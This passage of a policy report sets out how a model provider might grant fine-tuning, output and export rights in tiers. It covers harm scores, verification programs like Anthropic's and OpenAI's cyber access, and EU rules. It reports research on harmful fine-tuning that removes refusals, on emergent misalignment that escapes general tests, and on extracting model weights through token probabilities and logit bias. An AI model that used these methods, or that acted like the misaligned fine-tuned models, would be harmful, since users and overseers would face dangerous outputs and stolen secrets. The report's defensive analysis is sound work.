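Training on the same prompts with good answers produced shifts near zero, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Model size did not predict the result. The two newest models did best, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters may simply have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so repeating the training could give somewhat different numbers. Even so, the gap between models is wide enough that a provider cannot rely on another model's rating to judge its own.

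The usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open questions, is unreliable. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on it in this comparison, while their discrimination shift was 0.18. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also describes a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that common repairs, such as diluting the bad data or following it with good data, hid the misbehavior from general tests but left it in place for prompts that resembled the original training.

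Evidence also conflicts on whether more training can undo the damage. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 sound examples appeared to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could go wrong again.

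A provider has a better way to undo a bad customization job on its own servers, which is to delete the adapter or checkpoint and go back to the original model. This restores the weights exactly, but it can't retract outputs people have already received.

### Training settings

The settings for a job affect how much safety the model loses. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate up to about 0.00005, then levelled off at a high value. They measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 examples already chosen to damage safety, so the figure is not a safe limit for other models or data.

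In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful training settings could prevent accidental damage. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on harmless datasets while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data, and the number of batches combined before each update. They measured how useful each model was and how often it complied with harmful requests. They also tried weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training so that the final model stays closer to the original.

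For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the percentages of unsafe responses were:

| Training data | Ordinary settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.70 |
| Alpaca | 18.46 | 8.08 | 3.08 |
| Examples designed to make the model obey | 45.77 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Dolly, the best settings raised the usefulness score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, while weight averaging lowered it to 4.33. Much of the damage that earlier researchers blamed on harmless data therefore seems to come from poorly chosen training settings. Finding good settings took a lot of trial and error, so the provider has a reason to search once for each model and offer the results as defaults.

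These percentages make the method look safer than it is, because they come from a program that looked for stock phrases of refusal in the answers to fairly plain requests. On a harder set of prompts written to get around safeguards, the Dolly-trained model gave unsafe responses 57.50 percent of the time with ordinary settings, 48.85 percent with the best settings and 37.25 percent with weight averaging. Careful training helped there too, but even the lowest rate is too high to call the model safe.

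The bottom row of the table bears on the fourth question. The same hostile data did great damage under ordinary settings and none that Kim, Kwak and colleagues could measure under good ones. A customer with the rights to both supply data and choose settings can pick the settings that do the most harm. The provider can limit what a customer does with bad data by choosing the settings itself.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for why small changes are safer. Suppose the provider prevents a job from moving the weights further than a distance ε from the original model. Then

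safety gap after training ≤ L × ε + safety gap before training

Here the safety gap measures how far the model's answers fall short of the ones its safety training aimed for, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can worsen near the original weights. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the gap could grow by at most 0.2. But L is hard to measure for a large model, and the gap is an average, so it could hide a few terrible answers. A tight limit also leaves less room to learn. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it preserved safety well, but the model learned the new task less thoroughly than it did when safety examples were mixed in.

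Adapters seem to offer similar protection. When Kim, Kwak and colleagues trained on the Dolly dataset with LoRA instead of changing all the weights, unsafe responses fell from 15.96 to 3.72 percent.

None of this removes the risk of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained with LoRA for a single pass over the data, at a learning rate of only 0.00001, and most of their models still became misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved the models' behavior while letting them learn the narrow task equally well. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple fix.

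A limit on the learning rate is still worth having because it barely restricts honest customers. The clinical fine-tuning by Savage and colleagues, described earlier, never used a learning rate above 0.00001. If a provider's default were 0.00002, limiting the multiplier to between 0.5 and 2 would let the hospital use rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. A multiplier of 5 would raise the rate to 0.0001, twice the rate at which Guan and colleagues saw harmfulness level off.

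### Token probabilities

Rights over outputs mostly threaten the provider's secrets, apart from the danger that a model repeats confidential training data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that two harmless-looking features could together reveal part of a hosted model's weights. One was token probabilities. The other was output biasing, which lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely to appear. (It is missing from the earlier table, but a provider that offers it should list it as a separate right over outputs.)

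With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model. They did not extract its final layer, but estimated that doing so would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

The immediate harm was small, because one layer is not a working model and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the others. They were worried because the attack recovered exact weights from a commercial language model through its ordinary interface, which they believed had never been done before.

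OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces afterwards to block the technique or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed several changes, including a rule that a single request may use biasing or probabilities, but not both. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped customers from combining token probabilities with a feature that repeated the prompt in the output.

A rule against combining the two makes extracting information about ten times more expensive but doesn't end the risk, because biasing alone still leaks information. Removing biasing would be safer, but customers have good uses for it. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses it to adapt a model whose weights the customer cannot access, which is the kind of limited customization a cautious provider might want to encourage.

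This concern does not apply to models with public weights, such as those on Tinker. A provider offering custom loss functions for a proprietary model would need to address the risk, and could start by withholding output biasing from customers who receive probabilities.

### Exported weights

The provider cannot recall an exported copy of a model. It can demand that the copy be deleted, and a court may agree, but it has no technical way to remove a file from someone else's disk. If researchers find a new weakness in the model a year later, the provider can repair its hosted version, but the exported copy keeps the flaw.

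The provider also stops receiving any sign of misuse. Domingues and colleagues used downloadable weights to produce 104 fine-tuned models, many of them badly behaved. Their research was useful and they published it, but someone with worse intentions could do the same work in private.

The harm an export makes possible depends on what it adds to what is already available. An attacker gains little if the hospital exports an adapter for a public model, but exporting a proprietary model with unusual abilities gives an attacker something that was not available before. The right to export could therefore deserve a low harm rating for one model and the highest rating for another.

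### A worked rating

Suppose a provider scores each of the first three questions from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst.

| Score | How bad is the worst use? | Will someone notice? | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embarrassment or a small cost | Before release | Completely |
| 2 | Loss of money or a trade secret | Within days | It can stop the harm, but not recall past answers |
| 3 | Injury to individual end users | After weeks or months | Only in part |
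| 4 | Serious harm to many people | Perhaps never | Not at all |

The longer a harm goes on, the more damage it does, and it goes on until someone has both noticed it and undone it. A simple score that reflects this is

harm score = how bad × (noticing + undoing)

The result lies between 2 and 32. For the fourth question, the provider scores the right a second time together with its most dangerous partner. Here are three rights over a proprietary model that could give dangerous help if it lost its refusals:

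| Right | Alone | Partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| See token probabilities | 1 × (3 + 4) = 7 | Output biasing | 2 × (3 + 4) = 14 |
| Upload examples, train on preset values and sample the result | 3 × (3 + 2) = 15 | Free choice of settings | 4 × (3 + 2) = 20 |
| Export the weights | 4 × (4 + 4) = 32 | None needed | 32 |

Token probabilities alone score 1 for severity because the techniques Carlini and colleagues described all needed output biasing as well. Together, the two can expose part of a trade secret, which scores 2. Difficulty of noticing scores 3 because the queries look much like ordinary use, and difficulty of undoing scores 4 because nobody can make a competitor forget what it has learned.

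Uploading data scores 3 for severity because careful presets reduce the loss of refusals, but emergent misalignment could still lead the model to give someone dangerous advice. The severity rises to 4 if the customer can choose the settings freely, since they are then more likely to succeed in removing refusals altogether. Scans of the data may miss the problem for weeks, but the provider can delete the checkpoint once it finds out.

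Export gets the worst score on every question and needs no partner, since the customer can already do almost everything else with the copy.

The evidence supports some of these numbers better than others. An exported file cannot be recalled, but the claim that presets lower the severity of uploading from 4 to 3 is a judgment based mainly on Kim, Kwak and colleagues' small models. A provider that doubted that judgment would enter 4 and get 20 for uploading, even without free settings. A provider that tested every finished model thoroughly before release might lower the noticing score from 3 to 2, which would reduce the score for uploading alone to 12.

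The choice of formula is also a judgment. If the provider added the three scores instead of multiplying them, token probabilities and uploading would tie at 8 on their own and at 9 with their partners. Export would still come first, with 12. Multiplying puts uploading ahead of token probabilities because it gives more weight to injury than to lost secrets. A company whose main fear was a competitor copying its model might reasonably prefer another formula, or give the loss of a trade secret a higher score.

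The score also leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt the misuse. Biasing alone gets the same 14 as biasing with probabilities, although an attacker would pay ten times as much using biasing alone. A provider with good records of past abuse could add a fifth question about likelihood. Without such records, the number would be a guess, and a low guess could make a right look safe to grant even if its misuse would be catastrophic.

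## Grouping rights into tiers

A provider can use a harm score to decide which rights to guard, but not which customers should hold them. Commercial tiers today are mostly based on payment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the payments that move a customer up OpenAI's usage tiers: $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Payment is a reasonable test for how heavily a customer may use a model, but a poor one for training rights, because a malicious customer can pay a bill as easily as an honest one.

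### From tasks to tiers

A better way to group rights is to start from the tasks customers want to do. For each task, the provider lists a set of rights that would be enough to complete it, then removes one right at a time and checks whether the task would still work. For example, a retailer that wants replies to shoppers in its house style needs the right to upload examples. It would notice no difference without the right to change the learning rate, so it doesn't get that right.

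Some tasks need no rights over the model. In one scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, the owner of a powerful model runs security tests for other organizations as a service. Those organizations receive the findings without getting access to the model.

Every new customer starts in the lowest tier, with the right to prompt the original model, and moves up by showing a need. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults listed earlier.

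A provider should split a tier only when two groups of customers differ in both need and risk:

- The retailer uploads example answers, while a publisher uploads pairs of preferred and rejected ones. Their needs differ but the risk is about the same, so one tier can hold both rights. A split would give reviewers more to maintain and protect nobody.
- Two clinics need identical rights, but one has careless password habits. That clinic should fix its passwords. A second tier with the same rights and weaker conditions would only reward bad security.
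- A hospital wants to adjust the learning rate, and a security company wants the model to discuss malware freely. They differ in both need and risk, so they belong in different tiers.

### One ladder or four scales

In the simplest scheme, each tier grants more of everything than the one below it. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes such a scheme for a family of language models. Anyone may have the weights of the smallest model, the 10-billion-parameter model requires a licence or hosted access, and the 27-billion-parameter model also has a waiting list. This scheme poorly suits an organization that wants both the best model and full local control, so the developer allows licensed self-hosting in "select cases".

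*Beyond Release* (2025) instead treats access as several separate dimensions. Its comparison marks Llama 3.1, DeepSeek v3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all "yes" for fine-tuning, although customers could download only the first two, so a single label can hide differences in what customers are able to do with a model.

For customization, four scales cover most of the rights in the earlier table:

| Level | Weights | Data | Settings | Safeguards |
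|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sample the original model | Prompts only | Provider's presets | Fixed |
| 1 | Train, save and sample an adapter | Upload examples | Change a few values within limits | One control loosened |
| 2 | Merge adapters or start from an earlier checkpoint | Supply a reward function that the provider can read | Own loss function | Several controls loosened |
| 3 | Export the weights | Run the reward function on its own machines | Own training loop | Own filters replace the provider's |

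The levels rank rights within a column only. Level 3 for weights is far more dangerous than level 3 for data.

The hospital's discharge summaries need level 1 for weights, 2 for data, 1 for settings and 0 for safeguards. On a ladder, it has to stand on the step that meets its highest need, which is level 2. It would then also get its own loss function, and several loosened safeguards that it never wanted. If *m* is the customer's highest need, the number of surplus levels is

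surplus = (m − weights) + (m − data) + (m − settings) + (m − safeguards)

The hospital's surplus is 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4. The security company wants a model that finds flaws in software its clients pay it to test, and it has to run the reward function on its own machines because its testing system is secret. Its needs are 1, 3, 1 and 1, so its surplus is worse, at 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 6. That surplus includes the right to export the weights, which got the worst possible harm score earlier, so the company would receive a copy of the model merely because its test software is private.

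A designer could rearrange the tiers, for instance by keeping safeguards fixed in all but the top one. That would help the hospital, but a company that needed only one loosened safeguard would then have to take the top tier, along with all the rights included from the tiers below. Customers avoid surplus rights only if they need the same level of everything, and few do.

Four separate scales with four levels each make 256 combinations, too many for a provider to write conditions for. A workable compromise is to use the tier to set how much proof a customer must show, and the scales to set what the customer receives. The tier's bundle is then the most a customer can receive, and each grant includes only the levels that the task needs.

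### A provider with four tiers

Marlow is an invented company that hosts a proprietary model, which could give dangerous help if it lost its refusals. The model's default learning rate is 0.00002. Adapter size here means the length of the narrow side of LoRA's two small tables, which was 16 in the earlier example. The training token count includes every pass over the data.

| | Tier 1: Prompt | Tier 2: Preset | Tier 3: Adjust | Tier 4: Specialist |
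|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most a customer may hold | Sample the original model | Upload examples, train on presets, sample the adapter | Also change listed settings and supply a readable reward function | Also merge adapters, start from earlier checkpoints, keep the reward function private, write its own loss function or training loop, see token probabilities, have one safeguard loosened |
| Ceiling for weights, data, settings, safeguards | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |
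| Largest adapter size | No training | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Learning rate | No training | 0.00002 | 0.00001 to 0.00004 | Up to 0.0001 |
| Training tokens per grant | None | 5 million | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Proof required | Working email address and payment method | Registered organization | Tier 2 proof, a named person responsible, a written purpose, evidence of the right to use the data | Tier 3 proof, an outside security audit, an interview, a list of named staff |
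| Duration | While the account is active | 12 months | 6 months | 90 days |

Another provider would choose other numbers. Tier 3 allows the range of learning rates calculated earlier from a multiplier of 0.5 to 2. The top learning rate in tier 4 is high enough that it could weaken a model's safeguards, so Marlow tests every tier 4 checkpoint before anyone outside the project can sample from it.

The token limits keep jobs close to what customers said they wanted. A retailer that described a job of half a million tokens and then asked for 5 million would need to explain the increase. The limits would not stop a saboteur, because the 100 examples that Guan and colleagues used would fit easily into tier 2.

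No tier includes export. A customer that must run a model on its own machines will have to use a different one.

When a grant ends, the customer returns to tier 1 for new work. End users may keep using a finished model for up to a year after that, so that a hospital ward, for example, doesn't suddenly lose a tool because someone forgot to submit a form.

The retailer has 400 good replies of about 500 tokens each, so three passes over them total about 600,000 tokens. The presets are enough for this, so the retailer belongs in tier 2.

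**The hospital** belongs in tier 3. It has 20,000 discharge summaries, each about 2,500 tokens long with its supporting notes, so two passes over the data use about 100 million tokens. The hospital's reward function checks that every drug in the notes appears in the summary, and Marlow's reviewers can read that function.

Its grant must also name the end users. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) adopts the rule suggested earlier, that a model inherits the restrictions on its training documents. It also adds the reverse, in which an organization can choose the end users first and then train only on documents that all of them may read. The hospital therefore trains one adapter for the ward's physicians, using clinical notes, and another for the staff who already open patient messages, using those messages. The second adapter uses 20 million tokens, so both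 fit within the limit.

**The security company** sets 2,000 practice tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times at about 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of about 320 million tokens. The private reward function and the loosened malware safeguard both require tier 4. Combining them is riskier than granting either alone, because Marlow can't see what the company is rewarding in a model that refuses less. The grant omits merging, token probabilities, the custom loss function and the training loop, which tier 4 allows but this project doesn't need.

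Sometimes a customer needs a right from a higher tier only once. Suppose the hospital's adapter keeps leaving out rare allergies, and the hospital's data team wants a loss function that penalizes those omissions more heavily. Marlow can grant the hospital that one tier 4 right for 30 days, for one dataset and one adapter, after checking the people involved to tier 4 standards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends the same for a company's own staff, with access to model weights given only to those who need it and "for only the time that they need it".

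The hospital's temporary elevation expires after 30 days, but the adapter it made during that time remains, so Marlow should test the adapter before the hospital keeps it. If the hospital asks for the same elevation a third time, either it is in the wrong tier or Marlow has drawn the tiers badly.

### Three published proposals

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from questions that no filter can judge from the wording alone. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker would use the same words to ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Under the proposal, the model refuses such questions by default, and people unlock categories of answers by proving who they are. An identity check might unlock gene-editing protocols, while answers about viral proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul puts the cost of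 an identity check at under $2 per person. Even a crude system that demanded proof for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85 percent of queries.

At Marlow, this would suit the security company's staff. The model could answer verified testers' questions about malware and still refuse everyone else's, so Marlow might not have to loosen the safeguard for a whole adapter.

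The proposal controls answers but leaves open who may train the model. It also depends on safeguards that survive training. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can defeat enforcement inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. One of Wybitul's designs checks the answers with a separate classifier, which should still work on the hospital's adapter. Another stores sensitive knowledge in modules inside the model and monitors when those modules activate. Nobody has tested that design, and a customer's training might well spread the knowledge beyond the modules.

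Shah and colleagues come closer to covering training rights. They suggest that a developer write a policy on acceptable uses, check customers' identity and history, and compare later queries with the stated purpose. For fine-tuning, a customer might give its dataset to the developer's internal team, which would train and test the model before handing it over. This would work for the retailer's 400 replies. The team could not read the hospital's 20,000 records closely, and patients might object if it tried. With the security company's private reward function, the team would have little to inspect.

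Their most useful idea for Marlow is to keep two versions of a model, one with a dangerous ability and one without. The security company would train the first and the hospital the second. Uploading data with free choice of settings scored 20 earlier. Without a dangerous ability behind the refusals, the worst use might be injury to individual end users, and the score would fall to 15, the same as for uploading under careful presets. The lower score applies only if the ability is truly absent, and Shah and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model do more than hide it.

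The third proposal classifies whole AI systems. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers for learning, for exploration and for frontier AI. The first allows anonymous use and open weights, the second brings in registration and identity checks as ability rises, and the third admits only vetted organizations. Four measures each point to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

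T = max(ability, autonomy, consequences of the field, use and safety)

Suppose Marlow's model is near the frontier and scores 3 for ability. The retailer's use might score 1, 1 and 2 on the other measures, but max(3, 1, 1, 2) is 3. The retailer, the hospital and the security company therefore all fall into the top tier, and the retailer needs full vetting to adjust the tone of its emails. Toh and Jain let conditions vary within a tier according to how safe a system has proved to be, but they don't say which training rights a customer should get.

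The ladder has the same problem. Taking the maximum is sensible for deciding how closely to examine a customer, which is how Marlow uses it when one high need puts the security company in tier 4, but it works badly for deciding what the customer receives. MAIAM does raise a question missing from Marlow's table, whether the retailer needs a frontier model at all, since a smaller one would probably write good emails.

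Toh and Jain also want an independent body to define the tiers, because nobody checks developers who define their own. Marlow, for example, has a financial incentive to move customers up, since it earns more each time it does. An outside body could reasonably set the evidence required for each tier and audit a sample of grants, but it could not realistically approve individual settings such as every hospital's learning rate.

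### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A customer that changes a model enough can become a provider under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). As a rough test, the customer's training must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

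Marlow's customers are far below that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. If Marlow trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, a third would be 5 trillion, which is 5,000 times the tier 4 limit. Reinforcement learning needs extra compute to generate answers, but not enough to close that gap. The European Commission, in its *General FAQ*, likewise expects customers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

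A customer that doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, and can't estimate it, has to use a fallback threshold. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, which can be much stricter than a third of the actual training compute. If a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third would be 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fallback. A provider can spare its customers the fallback by stating the training compute in the grant.

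A customer that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the customer takes on the heavier duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

It may not be obvious who made the modification. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor when customers fine-tune through a provider's interface. Marlow keeps the weights, which suggests a regulator might look to Marlow first. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base enforcement on them. Its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the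 Commission's AI Office still prefers to begin by talking to companies.

Marlow should not use the one-third test as a boundary between its tiers, because sabotage takes only a tiny fraction of the computing needed to meet it. The test makes more sense as a trigger for paperwork. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it for now.

The hospital should pay more attention to a separate rule about uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that whoever modifies an AI system so that it becomes "high-risk" may become its provider. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the hospital could face new duties if its message sorter became high-risk, however few tokens it had used. Marlow might also have to help the hospital comply, which is another reason to ask for a written purpose in tier 3.

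### Customers who can download a model instead

The main objection to tiers is that they bind only the customers who stay. Anyone Marlow turns away can download another capable model and train it with any data and settings, without monitoring. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

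People who favor restrictions concede much of this. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless of the rules, so tiers can slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive but can't stop it. *Asymmetry by Design* grants that attackers can use open models just behind the frontier, and warns that shutting out defenders too would leave them exposed.

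They reply that a lead of a few months can be valuable. If the security company gets a new ability before attackers do, its clients can repair flaws that a downloadable model will be able to find half a year later. How much this helps depends on the target, since six months is ample time to fix a website but almost no time for a hospital scanner that runs the same software for ten years.

Tiers also prevent harms that have little to do with determined attackers. A retailer may accidentally weaken its model's refusals, a clerk may extract patients' details from a checkpoint, and a thief may take over a customer's account. These harms are no less likely at Marlow when a good model can be downloaded elsewhere.

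The objection is strongest where a downloadable model already has the ability. Withholding training rights then prevents little harm, and *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers may do better to promote access among defenders. Marlow should therefore rescore its rights whenever a comparable model appears, and loosen its tiers if the harm they prevent has shrunk. Strict tiers can also make training less safe. A hospital that waits two months for tier 3 may give up, download a model and train it with no safety tests, so deciding ordinary applications quickly is itself a safety measure.

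Some researchers are trying to build tiers into downloadable weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models that work normally as released but gain extra abilities when someone applies a secret key. The key lists which small parts of the model to swap with one another, and applying it rearranges about 5 percent of the weights. During pretraining, the model learns to work in both arrangements. The researchers then train only the movable weights on private material, with a penalty if the public arrangement starts to behave differently.

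The keyed version of the largest model, which has 650 million parameters, won more than 85 percent of comparisons on a standard instruction-following test, while the public version won about 15 percent. A smaller model recalled all 400 invented facts with the key and none without it. The method can add as little as 5 percent to the cost of pretraining, and it reportedly resists attempts to extract the locked abilities by fine-tuning.

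This could let Marlow release weights to the hospital and still hold back the abilities that only the security company needs. But the models tested were tiny by current standards, and the locked abilities were harmless stand-ins such as Spanish. Marlow would also have to build in the lock from the start of pretraining, because rearranging the weights of a finished model ruins it. If a customer leaked the key, Marlow could not change the lock on copies people had already downloaded.

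## Verifying customers for each tier

A tier's conditions don't protect anyone if an attacker can meet them with a false name and a plausible story. A hospital applying for training rights makes four claims, and the provider can check each one separately.

| Check | Question | Who gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Are this person and this organization who they claim to be? | Someone using an invented or stolen name |
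| Affiliation | Does this person work for the organization, with authority to act for it? | A stranger applying in a real hospital's name |
| Purpose | Does the organization need these rights for the work it describes? | A real employee with a harmful project |
| Security | Can anyone else get into the customer's account? | A thief who takes over an honest customer's account |

Strong proof of one claim about a customer does little to prove the others. A passport establishes a customer's name but not their employer, and staff at a famous hospital may still be careless with passwords.

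### Identity assurance levels

To verify identity, providers can borrow a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), written mainly for federal online services, defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) in the volume on checking applicants. A higher level means more confidence that applicants are who they say they are.

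NIST grades identity documents as fair, strong or superior. An employee ID card is fair, while a passport with a chip is superior because software can check the digital signature on the chip. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out what each level demands:

| Level | Documents | How applicants show that the documents are theirs | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One of any grade | For example, by returning a code sent to a confirmed address, or reporting the amount of a tiny payment to their bank account | Mass sign-ups, invented people, use of stolen personal details |
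| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | By a face match, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a secure login to an account linked to the document | Targeted attacks, basic forgery and theft of documents |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | In front of a trained agent, on site or at a supervised kiosk, who also collects a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgery and deception |

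At every level, the organization doing the check must compare the applicant's details, including a government identifier, with a reliable source. It must also send a notice to a confirmed address, so that if an impostor has used someone's name, the real person has a chance to find out.

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* tells organizations to choose a level for each group of users based on the harm an intruder could do with that group's permissions. At the hospital, someone posing as a physician could read draft summaries, while someone posing as the data engineer could train the model. Someone posing as the account's administrator could grant themselves both rights, so the administrator needs the most careful check.

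NIST places users who can see proprietary information at IAL2, and those with administrator access to servers at IAL3. Training an adapter on a provider's machines is closer to seeing proprietary information than to administering servers, so IAL2 is reasonable for people with training rights. IAL3 would suit people who can export proprietary weights, which is irreversible.

These levels apply to people. To verify an organization, a provider has to check a business register, but in many countries anyone can register a new company quickly and cheaply.

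These levels also cover only the initial identity check. NIST has a separate scale for logins. Its second level requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof besides a password), and its third requires a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake copy of the login page. If a login requires only a password, anyone who steals it can use the customer's access, however carefully the customer's passport was checked.

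### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The two most developed verification programs at AI companies are both for cybersecurity. Approved customers get a model that refuses fewer requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, but they don't get permission to change its weights. The programs are still the best available examples of how a provider can match the proof it requires from customers to the risk of the access it gives them.

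Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
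| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Most people allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator of its account must submit the application. Anthropic wants evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

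The evidence of purpose depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognized certificates
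- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security program, for instance through an outside certificate. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and applicants have to explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

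Higher tiers also have stricter security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys (the passwords that programs use to call a model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic gives conflicting instructions on keys for the two higher tiers, asking applicants to replace them weekly in one place and to turn them off in another.

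Applicants attest to these controls, and Anthropic largely takes their word. It can enforce a few through its console, which keeps a workspace (a separate area for one team) inactive until the settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic can't tell from the console whether a testing firm ran background checks.

For the two higher tiers, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application, up to a limit that also counts every administrator of the organization. If the customer exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

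Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. The customer needs a separate approval for each service it offers clients, and Anthropic currently accepts two kinds of service. In a managed service, the customer's staff use the model and give clients only finished work that a person has reviewed. In a constrained product, available only at the Defense level, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model freely. These rules stop a verified firm from passing its access on to unverified clients.

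### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has two levels of trusted access in Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red extends this to newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to specialized ones such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires an additional approval. An approved customer still has to turn Daybreak on for the request.

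Individuals can apply only for Blue. The company Persona checks their government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as device health. OpenAI considers the intended use and how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Since 1 October 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key. A passkey (a login credential used in place of a password) saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy off the device. When a member registers a key, OpenAI checks the key's signed information about its model and rejects two specific models. Because OpenAI can test the key, it is stronger evidence than a promise to use good security.

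A member who turns off the required account security can lose Daybreak access and has to verify their identity again to get it back. This makes sense because OpenAI can no longer be confident that the person using the account is the one it verified.

Daybreak is for internal use only. OpenAI sends companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner program.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

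The security conditions apply to model customization almost unchanged. Someone who breaks into an account with training rights can leave behind a damaged model that other people keep using, so hardware keys and short-lived API keys are at least as useful here.

When a provider limits the number of people in a tier, it should count only those who can train the model or change its permissions. A hospital might have three people who train the model and 600 physicians who read its output. A limit of 75 would be far too high for the trainers and too low to cover the physicians.

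Evidence of purpose is harder to transfer. Security testers have professional certificates and public credit for their discoveries. A hospital has an operating licence, but a retailer has nothing to show that it is qualified to teach a model its house style, although it needs only low-risk rights. A fine-tuning provider can also compare the stated purpose with the training data, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do when they approve a security tester. For example, a request to train on discharge summaries should come with files that look like discharge summaries. This check catches careless liars, but not the attacker described earlier, whose examples look harmless.

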